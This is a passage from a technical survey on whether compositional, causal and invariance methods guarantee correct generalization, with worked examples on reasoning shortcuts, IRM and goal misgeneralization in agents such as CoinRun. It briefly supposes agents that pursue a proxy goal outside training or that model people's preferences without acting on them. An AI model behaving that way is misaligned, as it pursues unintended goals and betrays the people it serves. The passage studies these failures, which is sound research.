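In *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) study a setting closer to learned goals. Each network's weights are a weighted sum of several modules, with a different mixture for each task. They prove that a suitably sized learner of the same form can solve new mixtures if it fits the training tasks perfectly, every module appears in training, and the modules are connected through tasks that combine them.

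The second condition is needed because modules that never appear together may be incompatible. If module A appears only with B, and C only with D, a learner can store the hidden units of C and D in a different order from those of A and B. Each pair works, but adding A to C combines the wrong units.

Schug and colleagues also experimented with agents in grid worlds. In one set of tasks, the agents' preferences for coloured objects were mixtures of modules. In another, each goal combined elements such as a target object and what to do with it. Modular networks generalized to new combinations better than standard networks, but they generalized less well when the training combinations were disconnected than when they were connected. The networks received examples of each new task, so the experiments show that modular networks can adapt to a new goal. They don't show that the networks would pursue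 the intended goal without those examples.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) applies similar ideas to language models. It gives conditions under which training data determine the separate skills, or modules, behind a chain of reasoning and the rules for passing information between them. A model that has learned these modules, rather than memorized whole patterns of reasoning, can reuse them in new contexts where their prerequisites hold.

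### Which shifts do the theorems cover?

Each theorem makes a prediction only for certain shifts.

| Theorem | What training must include | Shift covered |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse influence | Actions or influences over time with different patterns | Factors arise differently, but still produce images in the same way |
| Sparse tasks | Tasks that use different sets of factors | New weighted sums of the same factors, once the learner has labelled examples |
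| Additive decoders | Every value of each factor, but not every combination | New combinations of those values |
| Concept modulation | Each intervention alone, or all combinations up to the order of interaction | Several of those interventions at once |
| Modular networks | Every module, in connected combinations | New mixtures of modules, once the learner has examples |

None of these results covers CoinRun agents trained with the coin always at the end. If every action that moves the coin also moves the end, the sparse-influence rule allows the two positions to remain mixed. If both always move by the same amount, the sparsest description is wrong, because it uses the sum and difference of the two positions, and an action changes only the sum. Lachapelle and colleagues' theorem excludes this case by requiring the effects to vary. Yi and colleagues assume that anything possible under one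 attribute is possible under every attribute, so their theorem doesn't cover a shift that puts the coin where it could never be before.

Yi and colleagues' result can cover a shift that alters many mechanisms at once, provided that training included each change separately and each alters a different mechanism. For example, if training included separate changes to a game's lighting, its walls and its rule for placing coins, the result covers a new version that combines those three changes, but not a fourth change that never occurred in training. Dense changes during training are a bigger problem, because if every change affects every factor, the factors' patterns of influence are identical and sparsity can't separate them.

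The results are also fragile if the goal depends on interactions between conditions. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for opening a door and nothing for having a person behind the door, but loses 10 points if it opens the door into the person. If training includes each condition only separately, a learner that assumes an additive reward predicts 1 + 0 = 1 point for both together. It needs an example of the combination, or at least information that the two conditions can interact. In an extreme case, a penalty might apply only when ten conditions all hold, and data on the other 1,023 combinations would contain no sign of it.

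### When modular networks don't specialize

A modular architecture may fail to learn modular solutions. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) tested this on artificial data generated by a known set of rules. In the simplest version, each example contained two numbers and a label indicating how to weight them in a sum. The modular networks had one module per rule and learned how much each module should contribute to each answer.

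Ideally, each module would learn one rule. Mittal and colleagues show a case in which one module was never active and another handled two rules. Networks that learned how to divide the rules among their modules did only slightly better than a single large network. Performance improved further when the researchers assigned one module to each rule. Specialization helped a lot when there were many rules, but not much when there were few.

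Training didn't find the ideal division, even though every modular network could represent it. The networks received new examples at every training step and the label always indicated the correct rule, so neither a lack of data nor the architecture can explain the failure. A compositional theorem that assumes a perfect modular fit wouldn't have predicted it.

An architecture that matches the problem can greatly improve generalization. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) compares three types of network on functions that transform two inputs separately, add the results and transform the sum. All three can represent such functions. The type that processed the inputs in separate blocks generalized far outside its training range. When the target was a bell-shaped function of both inputs, each block learned the correct component,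 a quadratic function of its own input.

Weaker forms of modularity may have little effect. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) trained pairs of connected sub-networks and measured how far each specialized in its own sub-task. Its scale of structural modularity has a maximum of 0.5. On two of the three measures, specialization began to rise only above 0.49, when fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the sub-networks were present. A network at 0.35 could look clearly modular and show almost no specialization. According to the survey *Modular Deep Learning* (2023), even when specialized sub-networks emerge in ordinary networks, they are seldom reused and recombined.

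## Does a model that has the right factors use the right one?

A network may have separate variables for the coin and the end of the level and still run to the end instead of to the coin. Theorems about recovering hidden factors don't rule this out, because they concern what a network represents, not how it uses the representation.

Some AI safety researchers nevertheless hope that causal representation learning could help prevent goal misgeneralization by giving an agent a causal model of people's preferences. Such an agent could stay uncertain about which of several correlated features people care about, and ask for demonstrations in situations where those features don't occur together. If the mechanisms behind the preferences stay the same in a new environment, the causal model still applies there.

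Supporters of this idea acknowledge two limits. No method can separate features that are perfectly correlated in the data, although a few new examples may be enough to separate them once the correlation breaks. And an agent that models people's preferences accurately may not act on those preferences, just as a con artist may know exactly what a victim wants without trying to provide it. The closest formal work on this second problem is about classifiers that have one part for recognizing factors and another for using them.

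### Right answers from wrong concepts

A neuro-symbolic predictor combines a neural network with rules written by people. The network, called the concept extractor, turns an input such as a photograph into concepts, which are factors with a fixed list of possible values. An inference layer then applies the rules to these concepts to derive the answer. Developers usually train the system on correct answers alone, because labelling the concepts is expensive.

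*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights. Suppose its extractor reports a red light whenever it detects either one. The car then stops in exactly the right situations, so its driving never reveals the mistake. But if developers reuse the extractor in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on during an emergency even when pedestrians are in the road.

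This is a reasoning shortcut, in which a model gets the right answers using concepts that have the wrong meaning. As in goal misgeneralization, the training signal is correct and the failure appears only in new conditions. Here, however, the model is given correct rules, and only the meaning of their terms is ambiguous.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, show how to count the shortcuts in a task. Let g be the true concepts behind an input, α(g) the concepts that the extractor reports, and β the rules that turn concepts into an answer. The model answers every training example correctly if

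β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every combination g that occurs in training. The intended map is α(g) = g, and every other map that satisfies the condition is a shortcut. The count assumes that each input determines its true concepts and that these determine the answer.

The number of fitting maps depends on the rules, the combinations that occur in training, the maps that the extractor's architecture allows, and any further training objective. If all combinations occur and the architecture allows any map, each group of n combinations with the same answer multiplies this number by nⁿ, because the extractor can output any of the n combinations for each one in the group.

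### Sixteen ways to fit XOR

In the XOR task, each image shows two bits, and the answer is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. Two bits have four combinations, so there are 4⁴ = 256 maps from true combinations to reported ones. A map gives the right answers if it sends 00 and 11 to either 00 or 11, and 01 and 10 to either 01 or 10. Each of the four combinations therefore has two choices, so 16 maps give the right answers, and only one of them is intended.

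One of the shortcuts outputs 00 for both 00 and 11, and 01 for both 01 and 10. The first bit is always 0 and the second is the answer, so the network has done the whole calculation itself, and the concepts it outputs don't describe the image.

Now suppose the same extractor reads each bit separately. It can then compute only four functions of that bit: keep it, negate it, always output 0, or always output 1. The last two make the output bits equal in every image, so the answer would always be 0. Keeping the bit works, and so does negating it, because two bits differ exactly when their negations differ.

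| Requirement in addition to correct answers | Maps that fit |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Different combinations get different reports, so that a second network could reconstruct the image | 4 |
| Developers label one combination for each answer | 4 |
| The same extractor reads each bit separately | 2 |
| The same extractor reads each bit separately, and developers label one bit | 1 |

More images of the same kind can't rule out the negation, but a different task can. If the task is to tell whether three bits contain an odd number of ones, negating every bit always changes the answer. If the task is to add two bits, negation turns 0 + 0 into 1 + 1, which changes the answer from 0 to 2. In both cases, the only map left for an extractor that reads each bit separately is the identity, which leaves every bit unchanged.

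The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues describes a general result of this kind by Wang and others. Suppose the same extractor reads each of k inputs separately, and whenever all k inputs show the same concept value, the answer identifies that value. Then, as the share ε of wrong answers approaches zero, the share of wrong concepts is at most of order ε^(1/k). With two inputs, if 1% of answers are wrong, the bound allows on the order of 10% of concepts to be wrong. Unlike most identifiability theorems, this result doesn't require an exact fit.

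### When the model also learns the rules

Nobody gives an ordinary neural network the rules that connect concepts to answers. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, study models that learn both the concepts and the inference layer. They say that such a model has the intended semantics if

- each learned concept corresponds to one true concept, possibly in a different order and with its values renamed one-to-one, and
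- the inference layer undoes the reordering and renaming, and then applies the correct rule.

A joint reasoning shortcut is a model that fits the training answers perfectly but lacks the intended semantics. Its concepts, its rule, or both may be wrong.

Under this definition, the XOR model that negates both bits has the intended semantics. The same model was a shortcut when the rules were given, because people had already decided which reported value means "1". Concepts that a model learns for itself have no names yet, so someone can work out afterwards that its 0 means 1.

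Learning the rule makes the task much more ambiguous. An inference layer for two bits can be any of 16 functions, so there are 256 × 16 = 4,096 pairs of a map and a rule. Of these, 168 give the right answer for every image, but only 8 have the intended semantics. The other 160 are joint shortcuts, compared with 15 shortcuts when the rule is given. If the same extractor reads each bit separately, no joint shortcuts remain, because only the identity and the negation fit, and both have the intended semantics.

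Bortolotti and colleagues prove that a model has the intended semantics if it fits the training distribution perfectly and four conditions hold:

- Each input determines its true concepts.
- The true concepts determine the answer.
- The task has no joint shortcuts among models that report definite concepts for each true combination.
- The inference layer is never more confident about a mixture of two concept combinations with different answers than about the better of the two alone.

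The last condition, extremality, prevents a model from fitting the data better by spreading its probability over several concepts. Once the definite shortcuts are gone, this condition also rules out models that spread their probability this way.

The theorem covers both the factors and how the model uses them. A model with the intended semantics answers correctly even for combinations of concepts that never occurred in training. But missing combinations make the condition on joint shortcuts harder to meet, because the training answers don't constrain what the rule does with those combinations.

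### How often do shortcuts appear?

Even when shortcuts exist, training may not find them. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested this with three neuro-symbolic methods. DeepProbLog applies the rules to the concepts' probabilities, the Semantic Loss penalizes concepts that contradict the answer, and Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic. For each method, the researchers trained models with different random seeds until 30 of them fit the data almost perfectly.

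In one task, the models had to predict whether the number of ones among three bits was odd. Their input was the true bits, so they started with the right factors, and training included every combination. All the models still learned shortcuts. Nothing in training required them to pass the factors on unchanged.

In another task, the models added two handwritten digits, again with every combination in the training data. Between 83% and 100% of the models learned shortcuts, depending on the method. No model learned a shortcut in either task when the researchers made it read each bit or digit separately. The counts predict this result, since 65,536 maps fit the three-bit task without the restriction and only the intended one fits with it. In the addition task, two copies of the digit c must add up to 2c, which determines how the extractor reads c.

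Bortolotti and colleagues ran similar experiments with models that also learned the rule. All of these models read each digit or object separately. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

| Task | Do joint shortcuts exist? | F1 for answers | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two digits | No | 0.76–0.98 | 0.80–0.99 |
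| Say whether the sum of two digits is odd | Yes | 0.90–0.99 | 0.07–0.49 |
| Classify scenes of simple objects by a logical rule | Yes | 0.99 | 0.19–0.22 |

The models learned good concepts in the task without shortcuts and poor ones in the other two. In the odd-sum task, most models merged many digits into a few concepts, since the task depends only on whether each digit is odd. A model given the correct rule still scored only 0.43 for its concepts.

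### Do the counts predict which remedies work?

In these experiments, models learned good concepts when the shortcut count was zero. A tool called countrss can estimate the number of shortcuts before training by writing the task as a logical formula and counting the formula's solutions. An estimate made before training would meet one of the main requirements for a useful prediction, but these estimates have been less reliable in harder cases.

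One of these is a version of the addition task with only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, all of them either two even digits or two odd ones. The even pairs give the sums 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. If the extractor reads a 6 as t, these sums force it to read 0 as 6 − t, 2 as 8 − t, 4 as 10 − t and 8 as t + 2. All of these are digits if t is between 1 and 6, so there are six ways to read the even digits. A similar calculation gives six ways to read the odd ones. (The 2023 paper gives seven for each.)

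Labels for the digits 4 and 9 should be enough to remove every shortcut, because reading 4 correctly makes t equal to 6, and reading 9 correctly does the same for the odd digits. Marconato and colleagues tested this, and the next table shows the results. They also tested an entropy term, which encourages a model to use all the digits about equally often, and a reconstruction term, which rewards concepts that help reproduce the image.

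| Remedy | Concept F1, DeepProbLog | Concept F1, Semantic Loss | Concept F1, Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Entropy term | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Labels and entropy term | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| Labels, entropy and reconstruction terms | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.99 |

The digit labels helped little on their own, even though they should have ruled out every shortcut. Models trained with the Semantic Loss or Logic Tensor Networks still got nearly all the sums right, so training had found solutions that fit the sums but not the digit labels. Adding the entropy term helped greatly, although nobody has proved that it reduces the number of shortcuts. The shortcut count covers only perfect solutions, and training may not reach one.

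The size of the count is also a poor predictor of how badly a model will do. In a smaller experiment, the models saw only the pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3) and had to give each pair's sum, its product or both.

| Task | Readings of the digits that fit | Concept F1 for the three methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Product | At least 8 | 0.38, 0.76, 0.78 |
| Sum and product | 1 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.98 |

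Only one wrong reading fits the sums. It maps 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 0, 1 and 4, so it gets every digit wrong. More readings fit the products, but all of them get 0 right. The easiest digit to misread is 2, which appears only in a product with 0.

Models trained with the Semantic Loss fit the sums almost perfectly, yet their average concept score over ten runs was 0.00. If the two readings had been equally likely, the chance of getting the wrong one ten times in a row would have been about 1 in 1,000. As with counting arguments about goals, we can't infer from the number of solutions how likely training is to find each one. But the forecast for the combined task, where only the intended reading fits, was correct for all three methods.

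A few labelled examples can help if the training method uses them well. In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) give a model one labelled image of each digit, plus altered copies of it. The model compares new images with these examples, and training favours readings that both fit the answer and resemble the examples. With the even and odd pairs, the model read 96% of digits correctly, compared with 27% for a related method without labelled examples. For pairs of one even and one odd digit, which never occurred in training, it got 93% of the sums right, compared with 5% for the other method.

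Galván-López and colleagues also trained models to judge whether a 4 × 4 Sudoku board is valid. Swapping digits consistently throughout a board never changes its validity, so validity alone can't determine which of the 24 ways of naming the four digits is correct. The labelled examples raised digit-recognition accuracy from 32% to 99%. Without them, the models still judged 76% of boards correctly, so someone who checked only those judgements could have missed how poorly the models read the digits.

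Real images are harder. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues used DeepProbLog to choose driving actions from video frames described by 21 concepts, such as whether the road is clear.

| Training | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions only | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| With an entropy term | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| With labelled concepts | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| With both | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Labelling the concepts improved them but made the actions slightly worse. According to the 2026 overview, no remedy tried on this task removes all the shortcuts.

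If concept labels are unavailable, developers can train several models and check whether their concepts agree. When a task has no shortcuts, all models that fit perfectly must report the same concepts, so disagreement suggests that the task has shortcuts. Agreement is weaker evidence that it has none, because training may find the same shortcut every time, as it seems to have done with the sums. A method called bears therefore rewards the models for disagreeing while still getting the answers right. In the driving example, one model might report pedestrians as red lights while another reports red lights as pedestrians, but both would recognize green lights. Developers can use these disagreements to decide which concepts to label. A similar test for agents would look for policies that earn the same reward in training but behave differently elsewhere.

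### Right concepts, wrong rule

The models in most of these experiments had the wrong concepts, so the experiments don't show what happens when a model has the right concepts and must learn how to use them. Bortolotti and colleagues tested this with a biased version of the odd-sum task. The training pairs were two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. The test pairs were an even digit followed by an odd one.

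A model can fit the training pairs by answering "odd" only when the first digit is odd and the second is even. This rule gives the wrong answer for every test pair. The researchers trained some models with labels for the digits, and trained the inference layer of some directly on true digits and the correct answers.

| Labels for digits | Direct training of the rule | F1 on familiar kinds of pairs | F1 on new kinds of pairs |
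|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| No | Yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Yes | No | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The models without digit labels got nearly every new pair wrong. That is far worse than guessing, so they were consistently applying an unintended rule. The models with digit labels did better but still got most of the new pairs wrong.

This result is the closest parallel here to an agent that represents both the coin and the end of the level. Even if a model recognizes every digit, the training answers don't determine what it should do when an even digit comes before an odd one. Better representations can't fix this, because the rule over the factors isn't identifiable even though the factors are.

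Image classifiers also fail to use features they have learned. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied networks that relied on spurious features, such as the background behind a bird. They retrained only the last layer, which combines the learned features into an answer, on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the label. This matched or outperformed much more complex methods on standard tests, so the networks must already have contained much of the information they needed about the intended feature.

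In a follow-up paper, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), the same three researchers and Nate Gruver used this procedure to measure how much of the intended feature different networks contain. Ordinary training produced about as much of it as methods designed to resist spurious features, while architecture and pretraining made a large difference. Finding the intended feature inside a network is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. It does suggest that the network may be easy to repair, given data in which the intended and spurious features don't always occur together.

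### Do separate factors help under distribution shift?

Representing factors separately might make a model's goal more likely to generalize correctly, even if it doesn't determine the goal. Researchers call a representation disentangled if each of its variables corresponds to one factor. The evidence that disentanglement helps under distribution shift is mixed.

Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, trained models on a dataset of one million simulated images of a robot and tested them on new simulated conditions and on real photographs. More disentangled representations tended to do better on prediction tasks under these shifts. But Montero and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, found that models generalized only weakly to new combinations of familiar factors, regardless of how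 disentangled their representations were. They left some combinations out of training and tested whether the models could reconstruct images of them.

Dittadi and colleagues later extended their work to reinforcement learning, with 240 pretrained representations and more than 10,000 policies for a simulated robot. Many agents coped well with realistic shifts, including the move from simulation to a real robot. The researchers could reliably predict which representations would lead to robust agents by measuring how well a simple prediction task that used the same representation generalized. However, the rewards in these experiments didn't pit an intended goal against a proxy, so the method predicts whether an agent will stay capable rather than which of two goals it will pursue.

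## Do invariance guarantees protect against spurious features?

A network that represents both the intended feature and a spurious one may use either. Some training methods are designed to exclude the spurious one by comparing data gathered under different conditions. They rely on the principle of independent mechanisms, under which a predictor that uses only the direct causes of a label should stay valid in new conditions as long as the mechanism that produces the label stays the same.

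In this literature, an environment (or domain) is a dataset gathered under one set of conditions, such as the records of one hospital.

### From invariant causal prediction to invariant risk minimization

In 2016, Jonas Peters and colleagues turned this idea into a method called invariant causal prediction. It fits a regression on each subset of the observed variables in every environment and checks whether the errors have the same distribution everywhere. The set of direct causes passes this test, but other subsets may pass too if the environments are similar, so the method keeps only the variables that all the passing subsets share. It rarely selects a variable that isn't a direct cause, but often selects none.

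This approach doesn't suit images, because no single pixel causes a label. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed a method that learns the relevant features as well. They begin with an example in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The variance σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The table shows the best linear predictions of Y.

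| Variables used | Best prediction if σ² = 10 | Best prediction if σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | X₁ | X₁ |
| X₂ | 0.95 X₂ | 0.98 X₂ |
| Both | 0.09 X₁ + 0.91 X₂ | 0.05 X₁ + 0.95 X₂ |

Ordinary training minimizes the average error on the pooled data, so it relies almost entirely on X₂, which tracks Y closely. If something later sets X₂ to a million, the predictions are off by almost a million. Only the prediction from X₁ has the same coefficient in both environments. Invariant causal prediction can't find this correct predictor, because the noise in Y, and therefore the predictor's error, differs between the environments.

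Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a representation Φ of the input such that one classifier w on top of it is the best choice in every training environment. Let Rᵉ be the average error in environment e. The objective is to minimize

Σ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ)

over Φ and w, subject to w minimizing Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) in each environment separately. Solving this exactly is impractical for neural networks, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty:

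Σ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ (dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Here w is a number that multiplies the network's output. If scaling the output slightly up or down would reduce the error in some environment, the derivative isn't zero and the penalty applies. The weight λ sets the size of the penalty.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. They then coloured each image red or green so that the colour agreed with the resulting label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

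| How often the label agrees with | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The digit's shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| The colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| The colour, when shape and colour disagree | 57% | 75% | 4% |

The training labels here favour the spurious feature, unlike CoinRun's training rewards, which fit the coin and the end of the level equally well. Colour is right 85% of the time on average and shape only 75%, so an ordinary network that follows colour has learned the best predictor for its data. We can single out shape by also assuming that the intended relationship is the same in every environment. A predictor that is 75% confident in the shape is correctly calibrated in both training environments, but no fixed level of confidence in the colour is right in both.

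| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

IRM came close to the greyscale network, averaged over ten runs, but this took careful tuning. *Fishr* (2021) notes that the settings came from a random search over 50 trials, which gave a penalty weight of about 91,000. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) applied the original code to a different coloured-digit task, where IRM never did better than ordinary training.

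The practical penalty is also weaker than the condition it replaces, because it only tests whether rescaling all the outputs would help. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that the penalty can accept predictors that aren't invariant, and that these can perform worse than predictors from ordinary training.

For example, suppose 10% of the labels are flipped instead of 25%, the labels are +1 and −1, and training minimizes squared error. The best predictor from shape alone outputs 0.8 or −0.8. Another predictor outputs the same sign, but with magnitude 0.96 when the colour agrees with the shape and 0.29 when it doesn't. Both have zero penalty in both training environments. The one that uses colour has the lower training error, 0.27 against 0.36, so IRM selects it. Its test error is 0.76, while the shape predictor's is still 0.36. With 25% of the labels flipped,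 the shape predictor has the lowest training error of all zero-penalty predictors. Whether IRM selects the predictor based only on the intended feature can therefore depend on the amount of label noise.

### How many environments are enough?

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear problems. Suppose each observation consists of d numbers and the representation keeps r independent combinations of them. If a predictor is invariant across about d − r + d/r sufficiently varied training environments, it is invariant across all environments that don't change how the label is generated. They couldn't prove a similar result for nonlinear problems.

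Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a sharper threshold for classification. In their model, the label determines the average values of both invariant and spurious features, but only the spurious features' averages vary between environments. The learner observes a mixture of all the features and has unlimited data from each environment. With a linear mixture, the best solution to the IRM objective uses only invariant features if and only if there are more environments than spurious dimensions.

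Suppose colour and background both indicate the label and are equally noisy. Colour has strength 2 in the first environment and 1 in the second, while background has strength 1 in the first and 2 in the second. Each relationship changes, but the sum of the two features has strength 3 in both environments. A predictor can therefore use the sum and satisfy the IRM condition, but it fails in a later environment where the sum indicates the opposite label. A third training environment in which both strengths are 2 would rule out the sum, and no other combination has the same strength in all three. Each environment adds one equation that a spurious combination must satisfy, so ruling out more spurious dimensions requires more environments.

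Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that with too few environments, a predictor that ignores the invariant features can satisfy the invariance condition and make fewer training errors than the intended predictor, if the spurious features are informative enough. Colored MNIST is an easy case by this count because it has two training environments and only one spurious feature. Photographs can have many more, including background, lighting and camera.

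For nonlinear problems, counting training environments doesn't help rule out reliance on spurious features. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves like the intended one on inputs close to the training environments and like an ordinarily trained one elsewhere. With 100 spurious dimensions, it can match the intended predictor on all but about four in a million training inputs, and its invariance penalty is almost zero. In an environment far enough from those in training, it relies on the spurious features for nearly every input. If the relationship between those features and the label has strongly reversed, it is wrong more than 90% of the time.

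This predictor is like an agent that goes for the coin in every training level and for the end of the level everywhere else. The theorem proves that the objective permits such a predictor, but not that training would find it. To guarantee the right behaviour, the training environments would have to roughly cover the possible ones, and Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ordinary training should then do well too.

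*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports an experiment on Colored MNIST that supports the point about coverage. Adding an environment where colour predicted the label less strongly, but in the usual direction, left accuracy far lower in the environment where that direction was reversed than in the others. Adding an environment where the direction was reversed closed most of the gap.

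### Invariance and reward

Arjovsky and colleagues suggest extending their idea to reinforcement learning by treating episodes as environments. Amy Zhang and colleagues developed such an extension in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020). A block MDP is a family of environments with the same hidden states and dynamics but different observations, such as one game with several backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues' method learns a summary of the observations that predicts rewards and future states equally well in every environment. For certain classes of environments, they prove that the summary very probably contains exactly the features that causally affect the agent's total reward.

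This matters for goals because an agent can't pursue a feature that its summary leaves out. But the method needs environments in which the proxy's relationship to reward changes. If the coin is always at the end of the level, reaching the end predicts the reward perfectly whatever the background, so an invariance test can't exclude that proxy.

Now suppose the coin is away from the end in 2% of the levels in one environment and 10% in another, and agents that go to the end miss all of those coins. Reaching the end then earns the reward in 98% of levels in the first environment and 90% in the second, while touching the coin always earns it. Invariance distinguishes the coin from the end, but so do the rewards alone, as they do whenever the two goals earn different rewards in some levels. Invariance could still help training select the coin, since a large enough penalty can make a small difference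 between environments matter even if that difference hardly affects the average reward.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared IRM and many other methods with ordinary training on DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets. No method was consistently better than ordinary training. Later comparisons had mostly similar results. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) found that most existing methods only matched ordinary training on WILDS, a benchmark of difficult real-world shifts. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) reported nearly equal results for ordinary training and IRM on three of the DomainBed datasets.

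| Dataset | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| PACS (photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches) | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| VLCS (photos from four collections) | 74.3% | 74.5% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects in four styles) | 56.5% | 56.1% |

These benchmarks may be poor tests of protection against spurious features. According to *Spawrious* (2023), Colored MNIST is the only DomainBed dataset designed around a spurious correlation. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found that on most leading benchmarks, models with higher accuracy in familiar conditions also have higher accuracy in new ones. This pattern should not hold if a spurious feature helps in training and hurts in the test. They conclude that most benchmarks don't include the harmful shifts they are supposed to measure.

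Average accuracy can also hide such failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*) found groups of test images for which the usual pattern doesn't hold. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*) point out that training data from across the web may also already include the test conditions.

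### Causal features on real data

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the underlying idea more directly. They took 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and voting, and used existing research to judge which features cause the outcome. For example, they classified four of the 25 features in the diabetes task as clearly causal, including education and former smoking. They classified 17 as at least arguably causal and six, such as high blood pressure, as effects of the disease. They trained about 42,000 models on different sets of features and tested them in new domains, such as other demographic groups.

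In all 16 tasks, models with every feature were at least as accurate in the new domain as models with only causal features, within statistical error. Their accuracy also didn't drop more between domains. In seven tasks, the models with only clearly causal features did little more than predict the most common outcome. Five tasks included features that were effects of the outcome. Adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five, but in two of them a model that used only the effects did extremely badly in the new domain.

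In the eight tasks with enough training domains for IRM and similar methods, none of these methods did better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction found no causes in five of six tasks.

Nastl and Hardt also removed individual features and tried 500 random subsets per task to see whether errors in classifying features as causal could explain the results. The only notable exception was a task about predicting whether students answer a question correctly. There, dropping the feature for the skill being tested improved accuracy in the new domain, even though that skill is clearly a cause.

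### What defenders of causal methods reply

One reply is that the shifts were too mild. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, illustrate this with simulated data of the form

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r contains the non-causal ones, and s is 1 in training. If s is still 1 in the test, a model with all the features does better. If s is −1, the causal model does.

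Suppose there is one non-causal feature, independent of x, and that both features, both coefficients and the noise have size 1. The causal model has an average squared error of 1 + s², and the model with all the features has an average squared error of 1 + (1 − s)². The causal model is therefore better only if s is below one half, which means the non-causal relationship must lose more than half its strength. Colored MNIST has a similar threshold, since colour is the better predictor when it agrees with the label more than 75% of the time.

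Machlanski and colleagues also question whether the causal features were chosen correctly. They examined three tasks in which causal features did especially badly. Many supposedly causal features, such as place of birth and race in a task about income, had a relationship to the outcome that changed a great deal between domains, while many non-causal features had a stable relationship to it. Either Nastl and Hardt misclassified some features, or unmeasured variables affected both the features and the outcome.

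Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Shift Happens* that unmeasured variables can make non-causal features useful for prediction in new environments. Suppose hospitals differ in how ill their patients are, but nobody records severity. Sicker patients receive higher doses of a drug and recover less often. Within each hospital, higher doses help, but in the pooled data they go with worse outcomes. In a simulation with this structure, ordinary regression got the direction of the dose's effect wrong, and IRM behaved similarly. Adding a feature related to the hidden variable improved predictions in new environments, even if that feature didn't cause the outcome. This would explain why Nastl and Hardt's models benefited from non-causal features.

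A later version of the paper, *When Shifts Happen*, compares accuracy in new domains using Nastl and Hardt's categories.

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO (minimizes the worst group's error) | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
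| VREx (penalizes unequal errors across environments) | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

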